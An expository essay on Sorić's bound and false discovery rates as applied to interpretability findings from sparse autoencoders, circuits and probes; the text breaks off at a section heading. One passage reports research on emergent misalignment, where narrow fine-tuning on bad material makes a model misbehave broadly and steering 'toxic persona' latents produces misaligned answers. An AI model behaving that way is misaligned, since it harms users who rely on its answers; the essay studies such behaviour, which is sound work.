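# Sorić's bound on false discoveries and the reliability of interpretability findings

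## Hypothesis tests, discoveries and the searches behind interpretability papers

Sorić's bound is an upper limit on the share of false findings among the significant results of a large set of statistical tests. Branko Sorić published the reasoning behind it in 1989 and warned that a large part of the discoveries scientists make with such tests may be wrong. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. They often search through thousands of parts and publish the few that seem to do something they can describe, so Sorić's warning appears to apply to their papers.

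If a team searches tens of thousands of candidates and reports twenty, how many of the twenty might be false? To answer this, we need some vocabulary from statistics, and we need to know what the team does between the first candidate and the finished paper.

### Null hypotheses, errors and discoveries

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that there is nothing to find. For a unit inside a language model, the null might be that the unit's activity is unrelated to whether the input sentence is positive or negative in tone. The researcher collects data and computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null is true. The researcher fixes a level α in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null when the p-value is no larger than α. The probability of rejecting a true null is then at most α. Power is the probability of rejecting a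 false null, and so of detecting an effect that exists.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the finding is wrong, though readers often interpret it that way. The calculation also doesn't account for how many of the tested nulls were true. This omission may matter little for one test, but with thousands of tests, the share of findings that are false depends heavily on that number.

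In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) consider a researcher who tests m null hypotheses, of which m0 are true. The researcher rejects R of the m hypotheses, and V of these rejections are mistakes. Benjamini and Hochberg follow Sorić in calling a rejected null a "discovery", so V is the number of false discoveries. In an interpretability paper, a discovery is a candidate that passed the paper's test. Before the data are in, the number of discoveries is a random variable, written as capital R, and the observed number is written as small r.

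The table below shows the scheme with invented numbers: 32,768 candidates, 300 of them real effects, α = 0.01 and a power of 0.8. The entries are rounded expected counts.

| | Null not rejected | Null rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null true | U = 32,143 | V = 325 | m0 = 32,468 |
| Null false | T = 60 | S = 240 | m − m0 = 300 |
| Total | m − R = 32,203 | R = 565 | m = 32,768 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row. Of the 565 discoveries, 325 are false, or 58%, even though each test had an error level of 1%. A team that drew its twenty reported findings at random from the 565 should expect 11 or 12 of them to be false. It should expect about two if there were 3,000 real effects instead of 300, and 18 or 19 if there were 30. The answer to the opening question therefore depends heavily on m0, which nobody observes. Sorić's ratio, the expected number of false discoveries divided by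 the number of discoveries made, leads to a limit that does not require knowing m0.

The size of the search also matters, because the expected number of false discoveries can be as large as α times m. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a 1992 clinical trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. In one group of fifteen outcomes, nine had p-values below 0.05, and the trial report included no warning about the number of comparisons. Still, fifteen tests at that level produce at most 0.75 false discoveries on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for nine. With 32,768 tests at the same level, the average could be as high as about 1,638.

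### Features, circuits and probes

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers at each layer are its activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers once hoped to interpret activations neuron by neuron, but much of the search has since moved to other units.

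The most common source of such units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to express the activations of one layer as a combination of many learned units, under a penalty that keeps most of the units at zero for any input. Each learned unit is called a latent, or feature. Researchers add a label such as "sentiment" after training, usually after reading the texts on which the latent is most active. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, as a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Common usage covers any latent, whether or not its label is right.

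A network's computation graph shows which components feed into which, and a circuit is a small part of that graph that researchers hold responsible for a particular task. Counting the candidates is harder here because no team tests every possible subgraph one at a time. A graph with only 100 connections has 2^100 of them, more than 10^30. One well-known algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery, works backwards from the output, disturbing one connection at a time and deleting it if the output changes by less than a threshold. The single circuit that results is the product of many small tests, and the threshold determines how many connections remain.

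A probe is a classifier, often very simple, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it.

### How researchers score candidates

The score that takes the least compute for a latent is the correlation between its activity and a label across many prompts. Ablation sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching replaces the activity with the value the component takes on a different input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with activations patched in from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. Faithfulness measures how closely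 a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates or patches everything outside the circuit.

These scores can disagree about the same latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A ranking based only on activations had selected 39 latents for the task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, as an illustration, but they also found a mismatch between correlation and causal effect across four pairs of models and autoencoders. When an ablation had an effect, predictions from a linear probe got its direction right in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions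 from the model's own gradients. A latent can therefore pass a test of correlation but fail a test of causal effect, so whether it counts as a discovery depends on which test the team ran.

None of these scores is a p-value. To turn a score into a test, a researcher needs to know what values it takes when there is nothing to find. Shi and colleagues test a circuit by drawing random circuits from the same model and checking how often the candidate is more faithful than the random ones. Without such a comparison, a cut-off on the score lets some null candidates through at an unknown rate.

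### One search, from candidates to paper

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studies an SAE with 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The data are 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar searched the latents with a method that controls the error rate. A team working in the more usual way with the same model and data would take roughly the following steps, making a choice at each one.

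1. The team picks a model, a layer and an autoencoder. A different layer, or an autoencoder trained again from another random start, would supply a different set of candidates.
2. It picks the labelled prompts, and decides how to condense a latent's activity over all the words of a sentence into one number.
3. It may narrow the field. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity. That cut ignores the labels, so it is fair to count 512 tests from there on. If the team had used the labels to find its 512, all 32,768 would still count.
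4. It picks a score. According to Guo and colleagues, the usual ones are correlations, differences in average activity between the two classes, and a separate test for each latent.
5. It sets a cut-off, either a threshold or a round number such as the top 50. Often the scores are already on the screen by then.
6. It reads the sentences on which each remaining latent is most active, and drops the latents that have no theme it can put into words.
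7. It may test the remainder by ablation, or by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the output one way. It then also has to choose the strength of the push.
8. It names a few features in the paper, chooses which examples to print, and decides how much to mention of everything else.

Some of these seemingly technical choices change the outcome. For example, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that measuring the effect of patching in probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, can flip the ranking of the most important components. A team that tries both and keeps the clearer result has run two searches. The count m should include such variants as well as the latents.

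*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) documents a real search of this kind unusually well. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrow bad material, such as wrong health advice or insecure code, starts to misbehave much more broadly. The team ranked the 2.1 million latents in an SAE for GPT-4o by how much their average activity rose after the additional training, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They interpreted the ten only after this selection, using the texts that activated them most, and gave them labels such as "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice".

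The cut-off at 1,000 mattered. The "toxic persona" latent was tenth in the first ranking, but six of the ten were below 100th place, and the lowest was 573rd. A team that kept only the top 100 would have reported at most four of these ten features. The steering results are evidence against a chance correlation, because pushing the same latents in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the models that had acquired it. But the filters were a ranking and a comparison of effect sizes. Neither has a null hypothesis or a level α, so we can't calculate how many of the 2.1 million latents would have passed by chance.

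### What readers learn about the search

That paper states the size of its search. Many others probably do not, but the evidence is indirect because nobody seems to have published a count of how many interpretability papers leave out p-values or the number of candidates tried. Barez and colleagues write that existing work often presents carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results, failures and coverage statistics (how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for). Enkhbayar lists practices he considers common, including picking features that look interpretable, setting arbitrary thresholds and reporting correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. He was proposing a remedy, so he had some reason to describe existing practice harshly. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also includes missing corrections for multiple comparisons among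 the field's failure modes, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, come closest to a systematic check. They examined ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. Seven had neither a test that could have falsified the causal claim nor an analysis of how sensitive the claim was to its assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without clearly separating the measure from the assumptions the claim needs. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the proportions do not generalize to the whole field, and they checked causal assumptions rather than p-values. Still, their result is consistent with a literature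 in which high scores often take the place of formal tests.

For most such papers, a reader can count the reported features. The number of latents in the autoencoder gives a rough idea of m, though it leaves out other layers, other prompt sets and other ways of searching. The credits in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a large study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, mention three such ways: combining several prompts, training classifiers, and looking up the nearest neighbours of features already found. The level α is the hardest number to recover, because a team that kept its top fifty latents never set one.

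## Sorić's ratio, his bound, and how they differ from the false discovery rate

Sorić (1989) considered the usual methods of statistical inference correct but incomplete, partly because people can misunderstand a small α. They may assume, for instance, that only 5% of rejections at α = 0.05 are wrong. He also thought that a single result at such a level could not settle whether a null is false, so he treated every rejection as provisional. Scientists could, however, calculate an upper limit on the share of mistakes in a large set of rejections. This calculation requires the number of experiments as well as the number of discoveries, so he wanted scientists to register large sets of independent experiments with their p-values.

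Sorić wrote about many separate experiments. A search through a sparse autoencoder is closer to one experiment in which thousands of tests share the same model and prompts. His formula uses only m, r and α, so it can be calculated in either setting, but the shared data make the result less reliable.

The numerator of Sorić's ratio, E[V], equals αm0 if each test rejects a true null with probability exactly α. A team that doesn't know m0 could replace it with m, which is at least as large, and calculate αm/r. Sorić's limit is a little lower because it also takes into account that the more discoveries there are, the more real effects there must be, which lowers the largest possible m0.

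### Deriving the bound

Suppose a team runs m independent tests and makes r discoveries. If m0 of the nulls are true, the other m − m0 candidates are real effects. On average, α·m0 of the true nulls produce discoveries. If the tests also detect every real effect, the total is

r = (m − m0) + α·m0.

Solving for m0 gives

m0 = (m − r)/(1 − α).

Multiplying this by α gives the expected number of false discoveries, and dividing by r gives the bound:

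α·m0/r = (m/r − 1) · α/(1 − α).

Perfect detection is the worst-case assumption here, as Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) explain in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*. If power is 100%, every test that found nothing must have had a true null. The number of true nulls is then as large as the results allow, which also maximizes the expected number of false discoveries. If power is lower, some of those tests missed a real effect, so fewer of the nulls are true.

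If 1,000 tests at α = 0.05 give 100 discoveries and power is perfect, the number of true nulls, m0, is 900/0.95, or about 947. These nulls yield about 47 false discoveries and the other 53 discoveries are real, so the bound is 0.47. Other combinations of power and m0 also give 100 expected discoveries. If every real effect has power π, then m0 = (πm − r)/(π − α), which gives the following values.

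| Power | True nulls (m0) | Real effects | Expected false discoveries | Share of the 100 discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 947 | 53 | 47 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 889 | 111 | 44 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 667 | 333 | 33 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who knows only m, r and α can't tell these rows apart. The top row gives Sorić's bound, and the true share of false discoveries could be anywhere from that value down to zero.

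For the autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 2,000 discoveries at α = 0.05 give a bound of 0.81. In the worst case, there are about 32,387 true nulls, which produce about 1,619 false discoveries, and only about 381 of the discoveries are real. The team would need more than about 3,120 discoveries at this level, or 9.5% of the latents it tested, to bring the bound below 0.5. Using a stricter level is usually a more practical way to lower the bound. If 2,000 latents passed at α = 0.001, the bound would be under 0.02.

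The bound can be close to the actual expected share of false discoveries when real effects are rare. In the earlier example with 565 discoveries, only 300 of the 32,768 candidates were real and the power was 0.8. The bound is 57.6% and the actual expected share is 57.5%. Assuming perfect power raises the bound very little because almost all the nulls are true. The gap is large only when the tests could have missed many real effects.

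If r is smaller than αm, the formula gives a number above 1, which is useless as a limit on a share, so Sorić stated the bound with the condition that it is below 1. The derivation also substitutes the observed r for the expected number of discoveries. The two are close when there are many independent tests, but they can be far apart when there are few tests or when the tests tend to succeed and fail together. The formula can then give a value lower than the ratio it is supposed to limit. The cruder αm/r doesn't have this problem, because E[V] can't exceed αm.

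### From a warning to an error rate

Benjamini, who invented the false discovery rate with Yosef Hochberg, describes in *Discovering the false discovery rate* (2010) how it grew out of Sorić's note. According to Benjamini, Sorić argued forcefully against testing many hypotheses one by one without controlling the total error, and used the ratio only as a warning. Benjamini and Hochberg realized that a researcher could also use a quantity of this kind as a target, by choosing α to keep it low.

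Their first version was E[V]/E[R], the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. They already had a way to estimate m0 from the pattern of the p-values, so they could estimate this ratio for any α and choose the largest α that kept it under a limit. They submitted a paper in November 1989, the year Sorić's note appeared. Readers of the manuscript worried about what the rate should be when there are no discoveries. They then considered averaging V/R with cases of no discoveries counted as zero, or averaging it over only cases with at least one discovery. They chose the first, which is now the standard false discovery rate (FDR).

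Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the FDR because of how it behaves when every null is true. Any discovery is then false, so V/R is 1 if there is a discovery and 0 otherwise. The FDR therefore equals the probability of making at least one false discovery, which a researcher can make as small as desired with a strict enough threshold. They thought this protection essential for medical research. When every null is true, E[V]/E[R] equals 1 at any threshold, and so does the average of V/R over cases with at least one discovery. No procedure that sometimes rejects a null can guarantee to keep either of these below 1.

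In their 1995 paper, Benjamini and Hochberg explained why they had not kept Sorić's ratio, which they called "a mixture of expectations and realizations". The numerator is the average number of false discoveries over imagined repetitions of the experiment, while the denominator is the number of discoveries in the one experiment that took place. The ratio is therefore neither the share of false discoveries in that experiment nor the long-run average of that share. It also differs from the expected share given r discoveries, E[V | R = r]/r, which allows for the possibility that r is high because V, the number of false discoveries, is high.

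Benjamini and Hochberg's method still uses the idea behind Sorić's ratio. They proved that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the α that gives the most discoveries while keeping αm/r below a chosen limit.

Statisticians were slow to take up the false discovery rate. One objection to the 1995 simulations, which tested between 4 and 64 hypotheses, was that nobody used multiple comparisons for problems with 50 or 100. Benjamini writes that attitudes changed when genetic studies began to test thousands of hypotheses at a time.

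### Six measures of error in one example

If a team tests 20 candidates at α = 0.05 and all 20 nulls are true, it will make one false discovery on average. In this example it makes three. The probability of three or more is about 7.5%. The table gives the value of each measure in this case and shows how much the definitions matter.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| V/r | Share of this team's discoveries that are false | 1 |
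| E[V]/r | Sorić's ratio | 1/3 |
| E[V/R] | False discovery rate, with cases of no discovery counted as zero | 0.64 |
| E[V]/E[R] | Expected false discoveries divided by expected discoveries | 1 |
| E[V/R given R > 0] | Positive false discovery rate, an average over cases with at least one discovery | 1 |
| Local false discovery rate | Probability that a particular null is true, given its own test result | 1 for each candidate |

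All three discoveries are false, but Sorić's ratio is one third. With only one discovery the ratio would have been 1, and with five it would have been 0.2. Each additional false discovery lowers the ratio because it raises the denominator and leaves the numerator at 1. Sorić's bound for three discoveries in 20 tests is 0.30, which is lower still. The derivation treats the two discoveries beyond the expected one as evidence of real effects, and 20 tests are too few to support that.

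The FDR of 0.64 is the probability that the team makes at least one discovery, since every discovery would be false. It describes the team's procedure over many repetitions, including the 36% in which the team finds nothing. The statistician Ernst Wit, commenting on Benjamini's account, warned against a common misreading of the FDR. If a researcher controls the FDR at 5% and rejects r hypotheses, the share of those r that are wrong need not be 5%, even on average. The guarantee applies to the average over all repetitions of the procedure, and the average over only those with exactly r rejections may be different.

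Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, made a related criticism and proposed the positive false discovery rate as an alternative. If a researcher controls the FDR at 5%, then among the cases where they make discoveries, the expected proportion that are false is only guaranteed to be at most 5% divided by the probability of making any. Suppose a team tests 20 hypotheses, the null is true for all of them, and the threshold is so strict that the team makes a discovery in only 5% of repetitions. Its FDR is 5%, but every discovery it makes is false. This matters in a literature where searches that find nothing rarely become papers, because readers mostly see the repetitions with discoveries.

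The differences shrink as the number of independent tests grows. DasGupta and Zhang (2006), in *On the false discovery rates of a frequentist*, connect the share of false discoveries with a Bayesian quantity, the probability that a null is true given that its p-value was below α. They assume that the true effects are random draws from a common distribution, in which case the share converges to that probability as the number of tests increases. So in a search with thousands of independent tests, V/r and the rates built from averages should nearly agree, as long as the search is expected to yield many discoveries. Sorić's ratio would agree with them too, if the team knew m0.

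The local false discovery rate remains different however many tests there are, because it applies to a single discovery. Its original form requires a model in which the truth of each null is random. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) removes that requirement by defining the rate as the relative frequency of true nulls among tests that give a particular value of the test statistic. The local rate can vary greatly within a single set of discoveries. In the earlier example, 58% of the 565 discoveries at α = 0.01 are false. If the scores are normally distributed, the tests are one-sided and all the real effects are equally strong, about 17% of the discoveries with p-values below 0.001 are false, compared with about 91% of those with p-values between 0.009 and 0.010.

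A team that publishes its twenty strongest latents may therefore have a much lower error rate than one that picks twenty at random. If a latent has a valid p-value of 10^−8, a search through 32,768 true nulls would produce a result that strong by chance only about 0.0003 times on average, so the size of the search is hardly a reason to doubt it. A latent that only just passed can be less reliable than the average discovery. Weak results can enter the list of discoveries because a few other results are very strong, which Mostow and Xiang (2026) call the "free-rider" problem in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*. In one of their simulations, half the nulls were true and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a limit of 20%. The weakest discovery was more than 50% likely to be false, although the FDR itself would have been only 10% if the tests were independent. If a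 team chooses which discoveries to name by how easy they are to interpret, the average error rate is a poor guide to the ones it names, because they could be from either end of the list.

### What a high or low bound can show

Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates at α = 0.05. All 1,000 are real effects, but they are so weak that each test has a power of only 0.06. The team should expect 60 discoveries, none of them false because there are no true nulls. Sorić's bound is (1,000/60 − 1) · 0.05/0.95, or 0.82.

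The bound corresponds to a different situation that would produce the same number of discoveries. In this situation, about 989 of the nulls are true and yield 49 or 50 false discoveries, and the tests detect all 10 or 11 real effects. The share of false discoveries is then 82%, compared with zero in the other situation, even though m, r and α are the same. A high bound therefore means that a large share of the discoveries could be false, but it isn't evidence that they are.

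Repeating the tests on new data would tell the two situations apart, because more discoveries would pass again in the situation where most are false. If the team retested its 60 discoveries with the same power, about 13 would pass in that situation, made up of the 10 or 11 strong effects and two or three others by chance. Only about four would pass in the situation where all 60 are real. A low replication rate can therefore come from weak tests as well as from false discoveries.

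Even though none of the team's 60 discoveries is false, a reader would learn little from them about whether a latent matters to a model's behaviour. They are true only in the sense that the effects are not exactly zero. If the team used two-sided tests on normally distributed estimates, about a fifth of the discoveries would have the wrong sign, and all 60 estimates would be more than six times too large in absolute value.

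*Soric's Maximum False Discovery Rate* (2020), a post on the blog Replication Index, words its conclusion appropriately. It uses the low end of an estimate of how often tests in social psychology succeed to calculate a maximum false discovery rate of 82%, and concludes that social psychology "may be" a field in which most published results are false.

If the team has kept all its p-values, it can narrow the range. The p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real effects tend to be small. Storey therefore estimates m0 by counting the p-values above some cut-off and dividing by one minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is α, the estimate of m0 is (m − r)/(1 − α), and the resulting error rate equals Sorić's bound. A higher cut-off leaves out more of the real effects that the tests missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 p-values are below 0.05 and 400 are above 0.5. The estimate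 of m0 is 400/0.5 = 800, which gives 40 expected false discoveries, and the estimated share falls from 0.47 to 0.40. But the method can't separate true nulls from effects so weak that their p-values are also spread almost evenly. For the 1,000 weak effects with two-sided tests, a cut-off of 0.5 would lower the figure only from 0.82 to about 0.80.

A low bound is more informative than a high one. If 1,000 independent tests at α = 0.05 give 600 discoveries, the expected share of false discoveries among them is at most 3.5%, whatever the power of the tests. This holds even if we don't know which discoveries are real or how many real effects there were to find. Replication Index therefore presents a low maximum as reassuring about most of a field's significant results.

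But that reassurance depends on having the right α and m. Suppose a paper reports 1,000 tests at α = 0.05 with 250 discoveries, so the bound is 16%. All 250 could still be false in either of two ways. The team may have used the wrong null distribution for its scores, so that each true null had a 25% chance of passing instead of 5%. Or the team may have run 5,000 tests and reported only 1,000 of them. The textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* judges most limitations of the Benjamini–Hochberg method fairly unimportant in practice, but it calls the proper choice of a null hypothesis crucial. That choice is also crucial for Sorić's bound, because a low bound gives no protection if the test used the wrong null distribution.

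### When the tests are not independent

Sorić's bound also requires the tests to be independent enough for r to be close to its expected value. Tests of latents in one autoencoder are unlikely to meet this condition, because the latents are all computed from the same activations on the same prompts, and those that respond to similar texts will tend to pass or fail together. For example, if the positive reviews in a set of film reviews happen to contain more long sentences than the negative ones, every latent that responds to sentence length may appear to respond to sentiment.

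Dependence does not change the expected number of false discoveries. If each of 10,000 true nulls has a 5% chance of passing, 500 pass on average, however closely they are related. Dependence does affect how far the actual number strays from 500. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, points out that the expected number is easy to obtain but dependence greatly affects the variance, and that a formula based on independence is inadequate.

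As an extreme case, suppose all 10,000 candidates have true nulls and form 100 groups of 100 exact duplicates, so each group passes or fails as a whole. The number of groups that pass has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.18, so the number of false discoveries has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 218. If the 10,000 tests were independent, the standard deviation would be about 22.

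If the tests were independent, 700 discoveries would be about nine standard deviations above the mean, which would be overwhelming evidence that some effects are real. With the duplicates, 700 or more discoveries occur in about 23% of cases. The bound for r = 700 is 0.70, which implies that at least 210 discoveries are real, although all 700 are false. In about 3% of cases, there are 1,000 or more false discoveries, and the bound is 0.47 or less. In about 44% of cases, there are 400 or fewer, and the formula gives a number above 1.

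Counting each group of duplicates only once doesn't change the bound. That leaves 100 tests with 7 discoveries, and the bound is still 0.70 because the formula uses m only through m/r. The corrected count does show how little data the bound is based on. Seven discoveries when five were expected is too small a surplus to support much of a conclusion. A surplus of 200 among 10,000 tests looks far more convincing, but in this case it is the same evidence.

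Real data can be almost as bad. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels in biological datasets thousands of times, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each shuffled dataset, with an FDR limit of 5%. It found nothing in more than 95% of the DNA methylation datasets, but in some of the others it reported up to 20% of all features as discoveries. In a much smaller and more strongly correlated set of about 65 metabolites, the figure sometimes reached about 85%. The FDR was still under control, because it is an average and most of the datasets contributed zero.

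Kanduri and colleagues' results show that hundreds of discoveries can all be false. They suggest that a researcher with an unexpectedly long list should check whether the discoveries are strongly correlated, and should repeat the analysis on shuffled labels to see how often lists of that length appear by chance. An interpretability team could do the same with the labels on its prompts. Their data come from biology, so the exact percentages don't carry over to autoencoders, but the same problem can arise whenever many of the tests are affected by the same chance patterns in the data.

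The clinical trial with nine p-values below 0.05 among fifteen outcomes is a milder case. The formula gives a bound of 3.5%, and the cruder αm/r gives 8.3%. But all fifteen outcomes come from the same 421 patients. If one group happened to contain healthier people, several outcomes would improve together, so a figure like 3.5% understates the uncertainty.

### The warning as an argument about interpretability

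If m is the 32,768 latents, r is the twenty features that a paper reports, and α is the customary 0.05, the bound is 86, or 8,600%. A share can't exceed 1, so something must be wrong with the inputs. Running 32,768 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce far more than twenty discoveries even if there were nothing to find, so the paper must have used a much stricter filter or reported only a small part of what passed. For twenty discoveries to have a bound of 10%, each test would need a level of about 0.00006.

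Sorić's warning could still apply to interpretability papers in a more careful form. The argument would be that these papers search very large numbers of candidates, that the expected number of false discoveries is large compared with the number of discoveries, and that most published claims about features and circuits are therefore wrong. It depends on five premises:

1. **The null hypothesis that a paper tests is the denial of the claim it makes.** Sorić's calculation counts rejections of true nulls. If a paper rejects "this latent's activity is unrelated to sentiment" but claims "the model uses this latent to represent sentiment", the rejection can be correct while the claim is false.

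2. **The size of the search is known.** The bound is almost proportional to m when discoveries are rare, so a reader who misses part of the search will calculate a limit that is too low.

3. **The paper reports all its rejections.** The r in the formula is the number of candidates that passed the test. If 2,000 passed and the paper describes twenty, using twenty as r makes the bound a hundred times too large or more. If only successful searches become papers, counting the published tests makes it too small.

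4. **Results from different papers can go into one calculation.** A conclusion about a literature needs a total m, a total r and a common α. Papers that use different tests, or that study the same few models with the same autoencoders, may not supply a large set of independent experiments of the kind Sorić described.

5. **A high ratio shows that most of the findings are wrong.** If m0 were known and the tests were numerous and independent, a high ratio would be good evidence of this. Without m0, a critic can calculate only the bound, which was 0.82 for the 1,000 weak effects even though every discovery was real.

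## What makes a claim about a circuit or feature a false discovery

The first premise is that the null hypothesis a paper rejects is the negation of its claim. This is often hard to check in interpretability because a sentence such as "latent 4,012 is a sentiment feature" can mean several things, each with its own null.

### Four claims about one latent

Suppose latent 4,012 is more active on positive film reviews than on negative ones. A paper could cite this latent to support any of the following claims.

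| Claim | Null hypothesis | What could reject the null |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the latent's activity varies with the label | Activity and label are independent | Comparison with shuffled labels |
| Training: the correlation exists because of what the network learned | An untrained network of the same design gives a correlation just as strong | The same analysis on networks with random weights |
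| Effect: changing the latent changes the output | The average change in the output is zero | Ablation or steering |
| Mechanism: the model judges sentiment by means of this latent | An incompatible explanation fits at least as well | A search for rival explanations |

*ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a tool for finding neurons that respond to human concepts. To test against the null for the correlation claim, the tool shuffles the concept labels across samples and checks whether the real score is higher than the shuffled data would give by chance.

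Suppose latent 4,012 responds mainly to the word "wonderful". Its activity correlates with positive reviews, so rejecting independence is correct. But a network with random weights also represents different words differently, because each word enters it as a different set of numbers, and an autoencoder trained on that network might contain a similar latent. If it does, the training claim is false. If no later layer uses the latent, ablating it leaves the output unchanged, and the effect claim is false too. Even if ablation changes the output, several other latents may have the same effect, and the mechanism claim may still be false. Whether the latent is a false discovery therefore depends on what a paper claims about it, even when the p-value is the same.

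An effect on the output doesn't establish the training claim either. Removing a component from an untrained network will often change the network's output too, because the output depends on the activations.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things go together, what happens if we change one of them, and what would have happened in a particular case if we had changed it. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the evidence shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the evidence shows an effect on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal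 mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability papers often describe correlational evidence in causal language.

### When almost every latent passes

Suppose 30,000 of 32,768 latents pass a test for correlation with sentiment at α = 0.05. Sorić's bound is 0.5%, so we should expect at most about 146 of the 30,000 to be false discoveries, meaning latents that don't correlate with sentiment. The bound doesn't limit errors in the claim that the model uses a given latent to judge sentiment. If the model uses only 100 of the 30,000, that claim is false for the other 29,900, or 99.7%.

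This can easily happen when there are many prompts. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n for n prompts, so the smallest significant correlation at α = 0.05 is about 1.96/√n. That is 0.031 for the 4,096 film-review sentences that Enkhbayar used, and 0.002 for a million sentences. Exact independence is also implausible, because positive and negative reviews probably differ a little in length, punctuation and the kinds of film they discuss, and a latent that responds to any of these will correlate slightly with sentiment.

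The table below assumes that the true correlations of the 32,768 latents follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, a latent would then account for 0.04% of the variance in the label.

| Prompts | Smallest significant correlation | Latents that pass | Sorić's bound | Discoveries with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.031 | 7,500 | 18% | 2.4% |
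| 100,000 | 0.006 | 24,900 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 30,200 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

None of the correlations in this example is exactly zero, so no row contains a false discovery. The bound falls from 18% to 0.4% only because the team collected more prompts. The latents are the same in every row, and the model doesn't use them more when the bound is lower.

Real data can look like the bottom row. *Self-Report Measures of Procrastination Exhibit Inconsistent Concurrent Validity* describes a survey of 57,000 people in which 92% of 990 analyses were statistically significant. The researcher who ran them thought the results reflected small but stable relationships, not false positives. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* recounts a long discussion in psychology, associated with Paul Meehl, about non-zero correlations that seem to appear in any large set of behavioural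 data. If they always appear, the null hypothesis of no association is always false, and a researcher with a few hundred participants can find significant support for many theories, right or wrong.

Even if nulls are never exactly true, a significant result can be a false discovery, because researchers also conclude which way the difference goes and can be wrong about that. Replication Index's *Meta-Science vs. Meta-Physics* makes this argument in response to what it calls a popular view that false discoveries don't exist. The post looks at 4,394 placebo-controlled studies from 194 reviews of medical evidence, and counts a study as having the wrong sign if its result points the opposite way from its review's average. Of these studies, 14.5% had the wrong sign, but only 0.75% had the wrong sign and were significant. Sorić's formula gave a maximum false discovery rate of 7% for the same data.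 The comparison isn't perfect, since the 0.75% is a share of all the studies (about 2% of the significant ones) and a review's average could itself have the wrong sign. It still suggests that the bound was well above the actual error rate.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin propose that researchers calculate two things about a planned study: the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign (a Type S error) and the factor by which it is likely to exaggerate the effect (a Type M error). Both errors are most serious in small, noisy studies. Calculating them would not help the team with a million prompts, because its estimates are very precise and nearly all its signs are right.

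*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* favors testing against a minimum effect, which works better here. In the table's example, only about 400 of the 32,768 latents have a true correlation above 0.05 in either direction. A team that tested the null "the correlation is no larger than 0.05" would find most of these with a million prompts, and collecting more prompts would not add thousands of others. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, also takes effect size into account. His method uses an estimate and a standard error for each test instead of a p-value, and assumes that true effects are most common near zero. That assumption seems reasonable for latents, most of which probably have little to do with any given label. But even a large correlation would not establish the other three claims, so neither method tests them.

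### Networks that have learned nothing

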